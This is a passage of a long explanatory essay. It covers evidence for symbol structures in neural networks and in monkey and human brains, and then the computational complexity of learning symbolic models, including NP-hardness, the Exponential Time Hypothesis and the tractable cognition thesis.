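An edit like this might only be changing word order, so McCoy and colleagues checked with pairs of sentences. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth word to eighth. The same is true of "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In the first sentence, though, the adjective moves from a phrase about the subject to the object, while in the second it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order counted, the edit made for one sentence should work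 on the other. With prepositional phrases, it worked at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses ("who the professor stops"), it sometimes worked up to 61% of the time, so grammar and word order seem partly mixed there.

Other results give less support to the idea that networks contain the structures linguists draw. Roles based on word order fitted the representation at the full stop far better than roles based on grammar, even when the network doing the reconstruction had to produce a parse tree.

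The formula also partly failed on unfamiliar combinations. McCoy and colleagues fitted it without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested it on them. If a network stored "C in third place" as an unanalysed unit, the formula could not work out its code and could only put the leftover letters in the leftover places at random. That succeeds half the time with two unfamiliar pairs and one time in six with three. Most networks passed this test easily, but GPT-OSS did not pass it in arithmetic. In a validation run with two unfamiliar pairs, the formula got 43% of the sums right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Noise could explain this, but the model may also store numbers in sums partly as unanalysed combinations.

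Even where the formula works, it doesn't explain why networks in earlier experiments often made mistakes with "hedgehog" as an object when they had been trained on it only as a subject. This shouldn't happen if a network represents the word and its role separately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may shape systematic codes only for the combinations it includes, so that the codes look compositional but don't extend to new cases. That would make a network's systematicity more fragile than a grammar's.

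A short program could do all these tasks perfectly, so they are the most likely places to find symbol structures. The experimenters also had to propose the roles themselves. A good fit means the formula captures everything the network's vector contains, but the formula may draw distinctions that the network doesn't. Still, the experiments establish that the format in at least some systems is both symbolic and distributed. GPT-OSS builds these codes as it reads, layer by layer, without trying out candidate structures.

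### What networks' abilities say about people

Griffiths and colleagues take a different route from networks to minds. They start from three abilities that cognitive scientists have long treated as signs of symbols in the head:

- **Compositionality** is combining known parts in new ways. Image generators can draw a teddy bear riding a skateboard in Times Square, and language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.
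- **Productivity**, which Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from, appears in language models too. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and the novel text mostly followed the rules of grammar.
- **Inductive bias** is whatever leads a learner to prefer one solution when several fit the data. If someone says that "1, 2 → 3" is valid, one learner will guess that "3, 4 → 5" is valid too, and another might guess "3, 4 → 3", because it reuses the original symbols.

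Networks trained from scratch often have poor biases of this last kind. Meta-learning improves them by training the network on thousands of small learning problems, each with its own rule and a few examples, so that it gets better at learning from a few examples. Networks trained this way can learn made-up rules much as people do, with similar mistakes. They sometimes match people's answers better than a purely symbolic model does, because people don't follow the rules perfectly.

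Griffiths and colleagues argue that if systems without built-in symbols have all three abilities, those abilities are no longer evidence that human minds are symbolic. They still keep symbols at Marr's computational level, because the networks that show these abilities learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems.

The main reply is that networks need far more data than people do. Griffiths and colleagues put a person's linguistic experience at 10 million to 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, at least ten thousand times as many. When networks train on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, they handle language noticeably worse. Networks may therefore end up with the same abilities as people but lack whatever makes human learning so quick, and quick learning was a large part of the original case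 for symbols.

Seeing, hearing and handling things may not explain children's advantage over networks, since even networks trained on video from head-mounted cameras don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. The gap suggests that people start with something these networks lack, but it doesn't show that they start with a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues mention that babies seem ready to track objects and to look for causes, and either readiness could help a learner a great deal without being a built-in grammar.

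The DISCOVER results raise a different problem for the argument, which needs networks that have the three abilities without having symbols. If GPT-OSS has symbol structures inside its vectors, its success is not an example of doing without symbols. The two papers, which share Thomas McCoy as an author, are compatible because Griffiths and colleagues leave open that networks might succeed by implementing symbolic systems. Together, though, they weaken any quick inference from "a neural network can do it" to "it doesn't take symbols".

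### Sequences in the monkey brain

McCoy and colleagues do not claim that brains use tensor products. The closest evidence comes from monkeys remembering short sequences. Sequences require binding, as sentences do, because "top, then left" has the same parts as "left, then top".

In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), Xie, Hu and colleagues trained two macaques to watch two or three dots light up, one after another, at any of six places on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at the same places in the same order. The researchers had made neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, glow when active, and they used a microscope to follow 5,325 of them in 33 small patches. They analysed the last second of the delay, when the screen showed only the point the monkey was looking at.

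Xie and colleagues found that the brain activity for a sequence was close to a sum of patterns, one for each dot in its rank (first, second or third). With six places and three ranks, that takes only 18 patterns, whereas a separate pattern for each possible sequence of two or three different places would take 150. Each rank had its own plane in the space of possible activity, nearly at right angles to the others, and within each plane the six places formed a ring like the one on the screen. Subjects and objects have the same geometry in the hand-worked example, and Xie and colleagues connect it with Smolensky's tensor products.

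The code was distributed across many neurons. About a third contributed to each rank, and many responded most to different places at different ranks. For example, one neuron responded most to place 6 when it came first, to places 4 and 5 when they came second, and to places 3 and 4 when they came third. An observer could not tell what the monkey remembered from any single neuron, but could with a decoder, a program that reads places from the activity of many neurons. A decoder fitted to sequences of two dots also worked on sequences of three, and vice versa.

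The overlaps in the code matched the monkeys' mistakes. The planes for neighbouring ranks overlapped slightly, and more so for later ranks. The monkeys most often swapped neighbouring dots, and did so more often late in the sequence. The pattern was less clear in the second monkey's three-dot sequences, and not every patch of cortex passed the decoding tests.

Later experiments looked at what monkeys do with a sequence once they have stored it. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, each new item first entered a sensory region of the activity space that all items shared, then moved into the region for its rank. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mental programming of spatial sequences in working memory*, cued monkeys to recall a sequence either forwards or backwards. On backward trials, the items swapped ranks.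 In Xinhua's *Chinese Scientists Unveil Neural Mechanisms of Sequence Sorting in Macaque Monkeys' Brain* (2024), Zhenghe Tian explains that each item is first copied into its own temporary store and cleared from its rank, then moved into the other rank. Programmers use temporary storage in a similar way to swap two variables, because overwriting one first would lose its value.

Tian and colleagues describe this as part of a "symbolic system", and the swap is good evidence for this because it applies to a position regardless of what the position contains. Still, it is one operation on spatial positions in trained animals. A network could learn to reverse short sequences without being able to do anything else a program can do.

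Recordings alone also can't show that the brain relies on the code. An older experiment, *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence* (Histed and Miller, 2006), comes closer. While monkeys held two places in memory, the researchers passed small currents into a frontal area that helps control eye movements. The current changed the order in which the monkeys looked at the places, but not which places they remembered. This intervention is much cruder than editing an adjective in GPT-OSS, but it follows the same logic. It suggests that the brain can lose track of a filler's role while still remembering the filler.

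Training might have created the structure in all these animals. Bellet, Gay and colleagues (2024) partly address this possibility in *Spontaneously emerging internal models of visual sequences combine abstract and event-specific information*. They recorded from monkeys that were only watching pictures, and the monkeys' prefrontal neurons still had separate codes for the particular pictures and for the abstract pattern of the sequence.

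### Replay in the hippocampus

The brain also stores the order in which things happen. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, contains the place cells mentioned earlier. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that place cells that had been active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. Later recordings showed that the cells often fire in the order of the route, compressed into a fraction of a second, a pattern researchers call replay.

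Replay is relevant to symbols because it can do more than repeat the past. In 2010 Anoopum Gupta and colleagues found that rats sometimes replayed paths through a maze that they had never taken, put together from stretches they knew. In 2019 Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught people a rule for unscrambling pictures into the right order, then recorded the magnetic fields of their brains while they rested. Their brains replayed the pictures in the order given by the rule, not the order in which they had seen them. A signal for a picture's position in the sequence came slightly before the signal for the picture itself, as if the brain set up the role first and then filled it.

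A learned map could also produce much of this. If the brain knows which places or pictures tend to follow which, activity can spread along those links into new routes without any rule for combining parts. Signals that track position may instead reflect time or memory load. *Neural signatures of serial order access in verbal working memory* reports a human scanning study in which activity in the left anterior hippocampus changed steadily with a digit's position in a list, but later digits also come later in time and arrive when memory is fuller.

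Xie and colleagues' data don't exclude replay, and they see no conflict between it and the code they found, since a brain could hold a sequence as a steady pattern and also run through it at a finer timescale. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, found that timing plays a part in the prefrontal cortex too. Rhythmic coordination at a few cycles per second accompanied the binding of items to ranks, and it broke down on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. The planes are also used for planning. According to *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, separate groups of neurons simultaneously represent where an animal expects to be now, next and later, and the correlations between them reflect the structure of the task even at rest. The correlations at rest suggest that learning has built the task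 into the connections, as one would expect in a neural network.

### Symbols eliminated, implemented or approximated

Three readings of this evidence are in circulation, and they disagree about what follows for fast and slow thinking.

Eliminativists hold that a good theory of the mind can drop symbols altogether. A clear recent defence is Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. On this view, people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, first on paper or aloud, and later internalise rough approximations of the process. Even experts make mistakes in formal work, and they choose which step to try next by intuition. The essay's author once taught people some basic group theory through examples, and almost none of them could then make consistently correct formal inferences. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, take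 a similar position but hold that people also use symbols inside their heads. People use them to communicate, including with themselves, and to describe and guide a process that isn't symbolic. Silver and Mitchell point to brain scans in which the pattern for "celery" resembles the pattern for "tomato" more than the one for "airplane", and in which "house" and the Portuguese "casa" produce nearly the same activity. This is good evidence that word meanings are distributed, but it doesn't favour eliminativism, because the fillers of a tensor product can be distributed too. If eliminativists are right, symbolic search happens mostly with external symbols, and the argument from NP-hardness applies to that external work.

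Implementationalists, following Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave systematically only by containing a symbol system, as a computer's circuits contain a program. They would expect to find the monkeys' ranks and GPT-OSS's roles. This reading weakens the argument's fourth step the most, because fast thinking would run on learned features and symbols at once. NP-hardness would limit how much fast thinking searches, but we could not infer its format from that limit.

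McCoy and colleagues prefer an intermediate view, which Smolensky called limitivism in 1988, that networks approach a symbol system without ever quite becoming one. Their best evidence is a strange result about GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors for the full stop. The reconstructing network recovered 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's approximations of them, although it had trained only on the real ones. Apparently the real vectors contain a blurred version of a clean structure, the reconstructing network learned to rely on that structure, and the formula removed the blur.

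An implementationalist can answer that an imprecise implementation is still an implementation, just as a bad telephone line still carries words. This is reasonable if the deviations are only noise, but less convincing if they have a pattern. When people accept the invalid argument about cigarettes and reject the one about millionaires, the content of the sentences is affecting the inference, so they aren't making random errors in applying a rule. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models have the same weakness. A symbol system that worked on form alone would have no basis for treating the two arguments differently, but a network that only approximates one would, because its codes for the fillers carry meaning into every step.

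## Why searching for a symbolic model is NP-hard

Learned features can carry symbol structures, so the argument from NP-hardness has to rest on how hard it is to find the right structure among all the possible ones, not on a claim that networks lack symbols. Computer scientists have proved that several searches of this kind are NP-hard. The results depend closely on the format of the model and on how good the model has to be.

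### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow uses this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. Finding one is much harder, because there are far too many groups of 300 to try and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

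In this field a "problem" is a general question with endlessly many cases, here any network of friends and any size of group. Computer scientists look at how the number of steps grows with the size of the case, n. A method runs in polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. "Is there a route between these two towns shorter than 200 km?" is in P. Trying every combination usually takes exponential time, in which each additional item multiplies the work, often by two. At 100 steps a second, the difference looks like this:

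| Size of the case | n² steps | 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 4 seconds | 3 hours |
| 30 | 9 seconds | 4 months |
| 50 | 25 seconds | 357,000 years |

This is why faster neurons would hardly help: a thousandfold speed-up lets the exponential method handle only ten more items in the same time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time. "Does this network contain 300 people who are all friends?" is in NP, because a list of the 300 people is such a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the reverse is true is an open question, known as P versus NP.

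Computer scientists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns any case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, a thesis on complexity theory in psychology, works through an example that can be pictured as a museum with rooms and corridors. The corridor problem is to decide whether k guards, each standing in a room, can watch every corridor, if a guard sees only the corridors that lead out of that room. The room problem is to decide whether k guards can protect every room, if each guard protects the room they stand in and the rooms directly connected to it by a corridor.

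In a museum with three rooms, each joined to the other two, one guard can protect all the rooms but sees only two of the three corridors, so the two problems have different answers. The translation therefore adds an alcove to each corridor, open to the rooms at both ends. A guard in one room can't protect the alcove between the other two, so both problems now require two guards. The answers match in any museum without isolated rooms. Guards who watch every corridor also protect every room and alcove. Conversely, a guard in an alcove can move to a room beside it and still protect everything they protected before. Once all the guards are in rooms, protecting every alcove means watching every corridor. A fast method for the room problem would therefore give a fast method for the corridor problem, so the room problem is at least as hard.

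A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved this for satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Since then, proving that a new problem is NP-hard has taken only one reduction, from satisfiability or any other problem known to be NP-hard. Tens of thousands of such problems are now known. A polynomial-time method for any of them would give a polynomial-time method for everything in NP.

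### The shortest rule that fits the examples

One of these problems is set cover, which Richard Karp proved NP-hard in 1972. Suppose a school has to staff six lessons. Anna can teach lessons 1, 2 and 3, Ben can teach 4, 5 and 6, and Carla can teach 1, 2, 4 and 5. The problem is to find the smallest team that can teach every lesson, which here is Anna and Ben.

Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, used set cover to prove that a learning problem is NP-hard. A learner sees examples described by attributes and labelled positive or negative, and must find the rule with the fewest conditions that fits them. The rule joins its conditions with "and", as in "red and between 5 and 12 cm".

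We can turn the staffing problem into a learning problem by making each teacher a yes-or-no attribute, with A for Anna, B for Ben and C for Carla. Each lesson becomes a negative example that lacks exactly the attributes of the teachers who can teach it. We then add one positive example that has every attribute.

| Example | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra example | yes | yes | yes | positive |
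| Lesson 1 | no | yes | no | negative |
| Lesson 2 | no | yes | no | negative |
| Lesson 3 | no | yes | yes | negative |
| Lesson 4 | yes | no | no | negative |
| Lesson 5 | yes | no | no | negative |
| Lesson 6 | yes | no | yes | negative |

The rule "A and B" accepts the positive example and rejects all six lessons. No single condition does this, because A accepts lessons 4, 5 and 6, B accepts 1, 2 and 3, and C accepts 3 and 6. So "A and B" is the shortest rule, and A and B are the smallest team.

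The same holds for any number of lessons and teachers. Pick some of the attributes and join them with "and".

1. The positive example has every attribute, so the rule accepts it.
2. The rule rejects a lesson exactly when the lesson lacks one of the picked attributes, which means that one of the picked teachers can teach it.
3. So the rule fits all the examples exactly when the picked teachers cover all the lessons, and it has one condition for each teacher.
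4. Filling in the table takes one entry for each pairing of a lesson and a teacher, plus a row for the positive example, so the translation runs in polynomial time.
5. A fast method for finding shortest rules would therefore solve set cover quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

Richer rules don't help the learner. A rule that requires "not C" would reject the positive example, which has every attribute. Andres (2021) shows that "or" doesn't help either, in *Machine Learning I*, a set of university lectures that credits this construction to a 1988 paper by Haussler. Suppose a rule consists of several "and" parts joined by "or". At least one part has to accept the positive example, so that part contains no "not". It also has to reject every negative example, since the whole rule accepts whatever any part accepts. So that part is a correct rule on its own, and it is no longer than the whole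 rule.

### Settling for a rule that is good enough

Finding the shortest "and" rule that fits is hard, but finding one of any length takes no search. The learner lists every attribute that the positive examples share, joins them with "and", and checks that the result rejects the negative examples. For the table, this gives "A and B and C".

Haussler wanted shorter rules because they can be learned from fewer examples. A learner that keeps every shared attribute may need a number of examples proportional to the number of attributes, while for one that finds the shortest rule, the number grows only with the logarithm. If the true rule has five conditions and the number of attributes rises from a thousand to a million, the first learner's requirement grows a thousandfold and the second's by about half. Program-induction models get the same advantage by giving shorter programs more weight.

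Haussler instead uses a greedy learner, which always adds the condition that eliminates the most remaining negative examples. In the table, C eliminates four lessons, while A and B eliminate three each, so the learner starts with C. It then needs A to eliminate lesson 3 and B to eliminate lesson 6. It ends with three conditions, although A and B alone would have been enough.

The length of the greedy rule is limited, though. If the shortest rule has p conditions and there are m negative examples, the greedy rule has at most about p ln m + 1 conditions. For example, if the shortest rule has five conditions and there are a thousand negative examples, the greedy rule has at most about 35. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee much better for set cover unless P = NP. Still, the greedy learner needs only somewhat more evidence than one that finds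 the shortest rule, and far less computation. For these simple rules, a mind could get most of the benefit of short symbolic models without solving an NP-hard problem.

Changing the format of the rule can also remove the difficulty. Ronald Rivest showed in 1987 that a learner can find decision lists in polynomial time, as long as each test in the list has a limited number of conditions. A decision list is a chain of tests. For example, "if it lacks A, no; otherwise, if it lacks B, no; otherwise, yes" fits the table. The learner looks for any test that classifies some of the remaining examples without error, puts it next in the list, drops those examples and repeats. It never has to undo a choice, because a list that fits all the examples also fits any that remain. Finding the shortest list is hard, however, as Thomas Hancock and colleagues showed in 1996.

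In 1988, Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant studied rules made of three "and" parts joined by "or", such as "(red and round) or (green and long) or (yellow and soft)". They showed that finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard, even when the parts can be any length. But every such rule is equivalent to one that joins "or" conditions with "and", beginning "(red or green or yellow) and (red or green or soft)". With twenty attributes, there are only 9,920 "or" conditions of up to three parts, counting those with "not". The learner can treat each condition as an attribute and keep all those that every positive example meets. If a rule of the original form fits the examples, the new rule does too. Finding it takes polynomial time, though it may be too long to read easily.

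This weakens the argument's second step, which is about searching for "symbolic models", because the search can be hard when models are written in one format but not in another. A learner that only needs to make good predictions can choose the easier format, but one that needs a compact rule it can read and explain has less choice.

### Automata, causal networks, beliefs and programs

Rules with "and" are very simple models, and richer ones are usually harder to find. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest finite automaton that fits a set of labelled strings. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. For example, an automaton with two states can recognise strings with an even number of 1s by switching states at every 1. Automata are among the simplest kinds of grammar,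 so the result is relevant to how children learn language. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee an automaton within any fixed multiple of the smallest size. An automaton that merely memorises the examples is easy to build, but it is little help in classifying new strings. Using an automaton is easy, since it takes one step per symbol.

David Chickering proved a similar result in 1996 for Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. For example, arrows might run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass", with probabilities attached. Ten variables allow about four billion billion such diagrams. Finding the one that scores best on the data is NP-hard if a variable may have two or more arrows pointing to it, but polynomial-time methods exist if each variable may have at most one.

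These results concern learning a model, whereas the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence concerns using what one already believes, as when a juror decides what happened. Some pairs of propositions support each other, such as a hypothesis and the evidence it explains, and others conflict. The juror accepts or rejects each proposition. A supporting pair is satisfied if the juror accepts both propositions or rejects both, and a conflicting pair is satisfied if the juror accepts only one. Each pair has a weight, and the most coherent view satisfies the greatest total weight.

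As van Rooij recounts, Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proved in 1998 that finding the most coherent set of verdicts on a group of propositions is NP-hard. Their reduction starts from the problem of dividing a network in two so that the connections between the parts have the greatest possible total weight. If every connection becomes a conflict between two propositions, the best division is also the most coherent set of verdicts. The difficulty arises because some conflicts cannot all be satisfied at once. If three hypotheses all contradict one another, for example, a set of verdicts can accept one hypothesis and reject the other in at most two of the three pairs.

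Van Rooij criticises Thagard for writing as if every coherence problem were intractable. If propositions only support each other, for example, the best answer is to accept them all. Thagard also applies the theory to another easy case, the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. Once the viewer decides that one corner is at the front, the positions of the other seven follow.

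For programs in general, the search is worse than NP-hard, because no method can find the shortest program for every text, however long it runs. Suppose a method could. It would also give the length of the shortest program, so someone could use it to write a program that goes through all texts in order and prints the first one whose shortest program has more than a million symbols. If this new program has fewer than a million symbols, it prints a text that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. If it is longer, replacing the million with a large enough number leads to the same contradiction, because writing a larger number adds only a few digits to the program.

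Program-induction models avoid this by limiting the programming language or the running time. With a limit on running time, the shortest program becomes computable, but finding it can still be hard. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, using a randomized reduction, that it is NP-hard to find a short, fast program that fits a set of labelled examples.

### Worst cases and growing inputs

A proof of NP-hardness is about the worst case as the input grows without limit, and most of these proofs concern finding the exact best answer. The greedy learner avoids this difficulty by accepting an answer that may not be the best. A learner can also avoid it if the examples are helpful or the input is small.

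Suppose a teacher chooses near misses, which are negative examples that lack only one attribute. The rule must contain each missing attribute, so the learner can read the shortest rule directly off the examples. If every negative example lacks two attributes, the task is the corridor problem, with attributes as rooms and examples as corridors, and it is NP-hard. We can therefore infer little from NP-hardness about a child whose parents choose good examples.

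Computers often benefit from easy cases too. Programs for satisfiability problems solve many industrial formulas with huge numbers of variables. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, guesses a value for a variable and works out what follows, much as people do with DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition to the formula that rules out the combination of guesses that caused it. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, such solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems people care about.

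The size of the input matters just as much. Three attributes allow only seven "and" rules, and ten allow 1,023, which a computer can check in an instant and a patient person in an afternoon. NP-hardness describes how the work grows with the input, but not how large people's inputs are. It also doesn't show whether the time explodes with the whole input or only with some part that stays small, which is the question behind fixed-parameter tractability.

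### More than polynomial is not the same as exponential

Writers often add that NP-hard problems take exponential time. Van Rooij's thesis does this when it says that a problem without a polynomial-time method needs exponential time or worse. But P ≠ NP implies only that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, and there is a lot of room between the two:

| n | n² | 2^√n | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
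| 100 | 10,000 | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | about 10^30 | about 10^3,010 |

The function 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial but stays far below 2^n. Some NP-hard problems can be solved in roughly this much time, such as deciding whether three colours are enough for a map in which neighbouring countries must differ. Every map of n countries has a group of countries, at most proportional to √n in number, that separates the rest into parts with no common border. A program can try every colouring of that group and then handle each part separately in the same way. This takes roughly 2^(c√n) time, where c is a constant.

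To say that a problem takes exponential time, researchers needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition has at most three parts, as in "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)". With n variables there are 2^n ways to choose true and false. The hypothesis says that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every method, including any found in the future, needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

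AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding whether any exist. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, and the paper's result has a formal proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, a day before Anthropic published. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as a polynomial multiplied by 2^O(n log log n/√log n), where the O omits a constant factor.

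The saving is real, but it appears too slowly to help with any problem a person might face. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would drop to half of n only when n reached 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), using OpenAI's own settings, that the method tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that the new method will never beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

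*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), which appeared soon after the refutations, lists problems that would also get methods faster than exponential, including the corridor problem and set cover with a fixed limit on the size of each set. The improvement carries over to "and" rules when each attribute rules out only a few negative examples. Other problems don't benefit. Fortnow points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, still take roughly 2^n steps. Translating it into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the saving disappears.

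An older and more cautious conjecture, made by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990, is that for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, satisfiability for a formula of length L takes more than 2^(L^c) steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new methods are consistent with this conjecture, and that many results based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents. One can still claim that the corridor problem takes nearly exponential time, but only as a conjecture that goes well beyond P ≠ NP.

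The argument about fast and slow thinking doesn't need a claim that strong. Its third step says that a brain can't solve NP-hard problems quickly in general, and P ≠ NP is enough for this if "quickly" means in polynomial time. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or from machines. Even if someone proved that P = NP, the method might be too slow for a brain to use. A method that took n^100 steps would run in polynomial time, but it would need 10^100 steps for a problem with ten items.

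## Whether NP-hardness rules out a theory of the mind

If P ≠ NP, no brain can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. Many cognitive scientists go further and reject any theory that requires the mind to solve such a problem. On this view, a researcher could reject, without running an experiment, the claim that people always find the shortest rule or the most coherent verdict. Others think such a theory can still hold, because people might take shortcuts or rarely meet the hard cases.

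### The tractable cognition thesis

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to explain the basic difficulty. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good alone but terrible together, so nobody can find the best salad by judging one ingredient at a time. Suppose that any combination might taste unexpectedly good or bad, and that a person could imagine 10,000 salads a second. Going through every salad would take under two minutes with 20 ingredients, 30 hours with 30 and about 3,600 years with 50. Someone who only checks which pairs of ingredients clash needs at most n² steps for n ingredients, and could check 100 ingredients in one second. The theory that people always choose the best salad may fit their behaviour at small salad bars, but it can't be true of large ones.

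*The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) discusses the general principle that a mind has limited time and memory, so it can compute only functions that are computable within those limits. This constrains theories at Marr's computational level, which specify the problem and leave the procedure open. It applies to learned features as much as to symbols. Most computer scientists accept the invariance thesis, that the time a problem takes on any two realistic machines, including neural networks, differs at most polynomially. Switching from symbols to learned features therefore can't by itself make a hard problem easy.

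The thesis casts doubt on many theories. Van Rooij (2018) lists theories of belief updating, planning, grammar learning, categorisation and similarity judgments that researchers have found intractable. The list also includes logic, because checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent is NP-hard. Someone might believe "Anna or Ben will come", "if Anna comes, so will Ben" and "Ben won't come". Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, so a person can't check a large set of beliefs by comparing them in pairs.

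Researchers have drawn different lessons from NP-hardness results. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater concluded that logic is the wrong model of everyday reasoning, though they admit that their preferred alternative, Bayesian inference, is also NP-hard. Hector Levesque concluded that people must use some restricted form of logic. Thagard kept the theory of coherence unchanged and proposed that people compute it approximately. Van Rooij accepts only Levesque's kind of response, since one hardness result can't discredit a whole framework.

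### Polynomial time or one small parameter

The thesis needs a definition of "tractable". Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that the mind computes only functions that can be computed in polynomial time, and many others have assumed the same. Van Rooij calls this the P-Cognition thesis and considers it too strict. The alternative, the FPT-Cognition thesis, also allows functions that are fixed-parameter tractable, if the parameter is small in practice.

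Guarding a museum's corridors is a good example. Every corridor needs a guard in the room at one end or the other, so an algorithm can pick any corridor and try both ends. For each choice, it drops the corridors that guard can see and picks another from those left. With k guards there are at most k rounds, and so at most 2^k sequences of choices to check, each taking about n steps in a museum with n rooms. For ten guards and 1,000 rooms, that is about a million steps (1,024 × 1,000), which take 100 seconds at 10,000 steps a second. Trying every group of ten rooms would take more than 800 billion years.

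A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where c is a constant and f may grow very fast but depends only on the parameter k. The problem of protecting every room doesn't seem to be fixed-parameter tractable. A guard in any adjoining room can protect a given room, so each choice may have hundreds of options, and the known methods take roughly n^k steps. Van Rooij reports that an f(k) × n^c method for this problem would yield one for every problem in a large class, and researchers know of none for many of those problems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was another reason to expect no f(k) × n^c method, until OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The table gives the times for ten guards at 10,000 steps a second.

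| Rooms | 2^n steps | n^10 steps | 2^10 × n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 minutes | 32 years | 2 seconds |
| 50 | 3,600 years | 310,000 years | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 | about 10^290 years | about 10^18 years | 1.7 minutes |

The same idea helps Thagard's juror. Van Rooij describes a method that takes roughly 2^c × n³ steps, where n is the number of propositions and c is the number of conflicting pairs. It tries the ways of handling the conflicts, then uses a polynomial-time procedure for the rest. A case with 30 propositions and six conflicts would take about three minutes, compared with 30 hours for trying every set of verdicts.

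One weakness of this looser thesis is that it doesn't define "small". Every problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the whole input, so van Rooij has to exclude that case explicitly. The function f can also grow too fast to be practical. In one of van Rooij's examples, the work grows with the factorial of 2^m, which for m = 5 is a 36-digit number. To apply the thesis, a researcher has to find out how large the parameters are for real people in real tasks. Szymanik and Verbrugge (2019), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, report several cases in which the strict thesis fails and the looser one holds, and one in social reasoning where neither kind of complexity matches how hard people find the task.

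### The dispute over visual matching

Visual search is a test case for the strict thesis. Tsotsos (1989), in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, asked how hard it is to look for a target in a display. Part of the task is matching, or deciding whether a goal image appears in a noisy test image. In a simplified version, each pixel gets two scores, the difference between its brightness in the two images and the product of the two brightnesses. A match is a set of pixels whose products add up to at least a set minimum and whose differences add up to no more than a set maximum.

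If we can tell from the target which pixels to compare, one pass through them is enough. In the bottom-up version, nothing guides the choice, and any set of pixels is a candidate, even a scattered one. An image of 5 by 5 pixels has about 34 million such sets. Tsotsos proved that this version is NP-hard.

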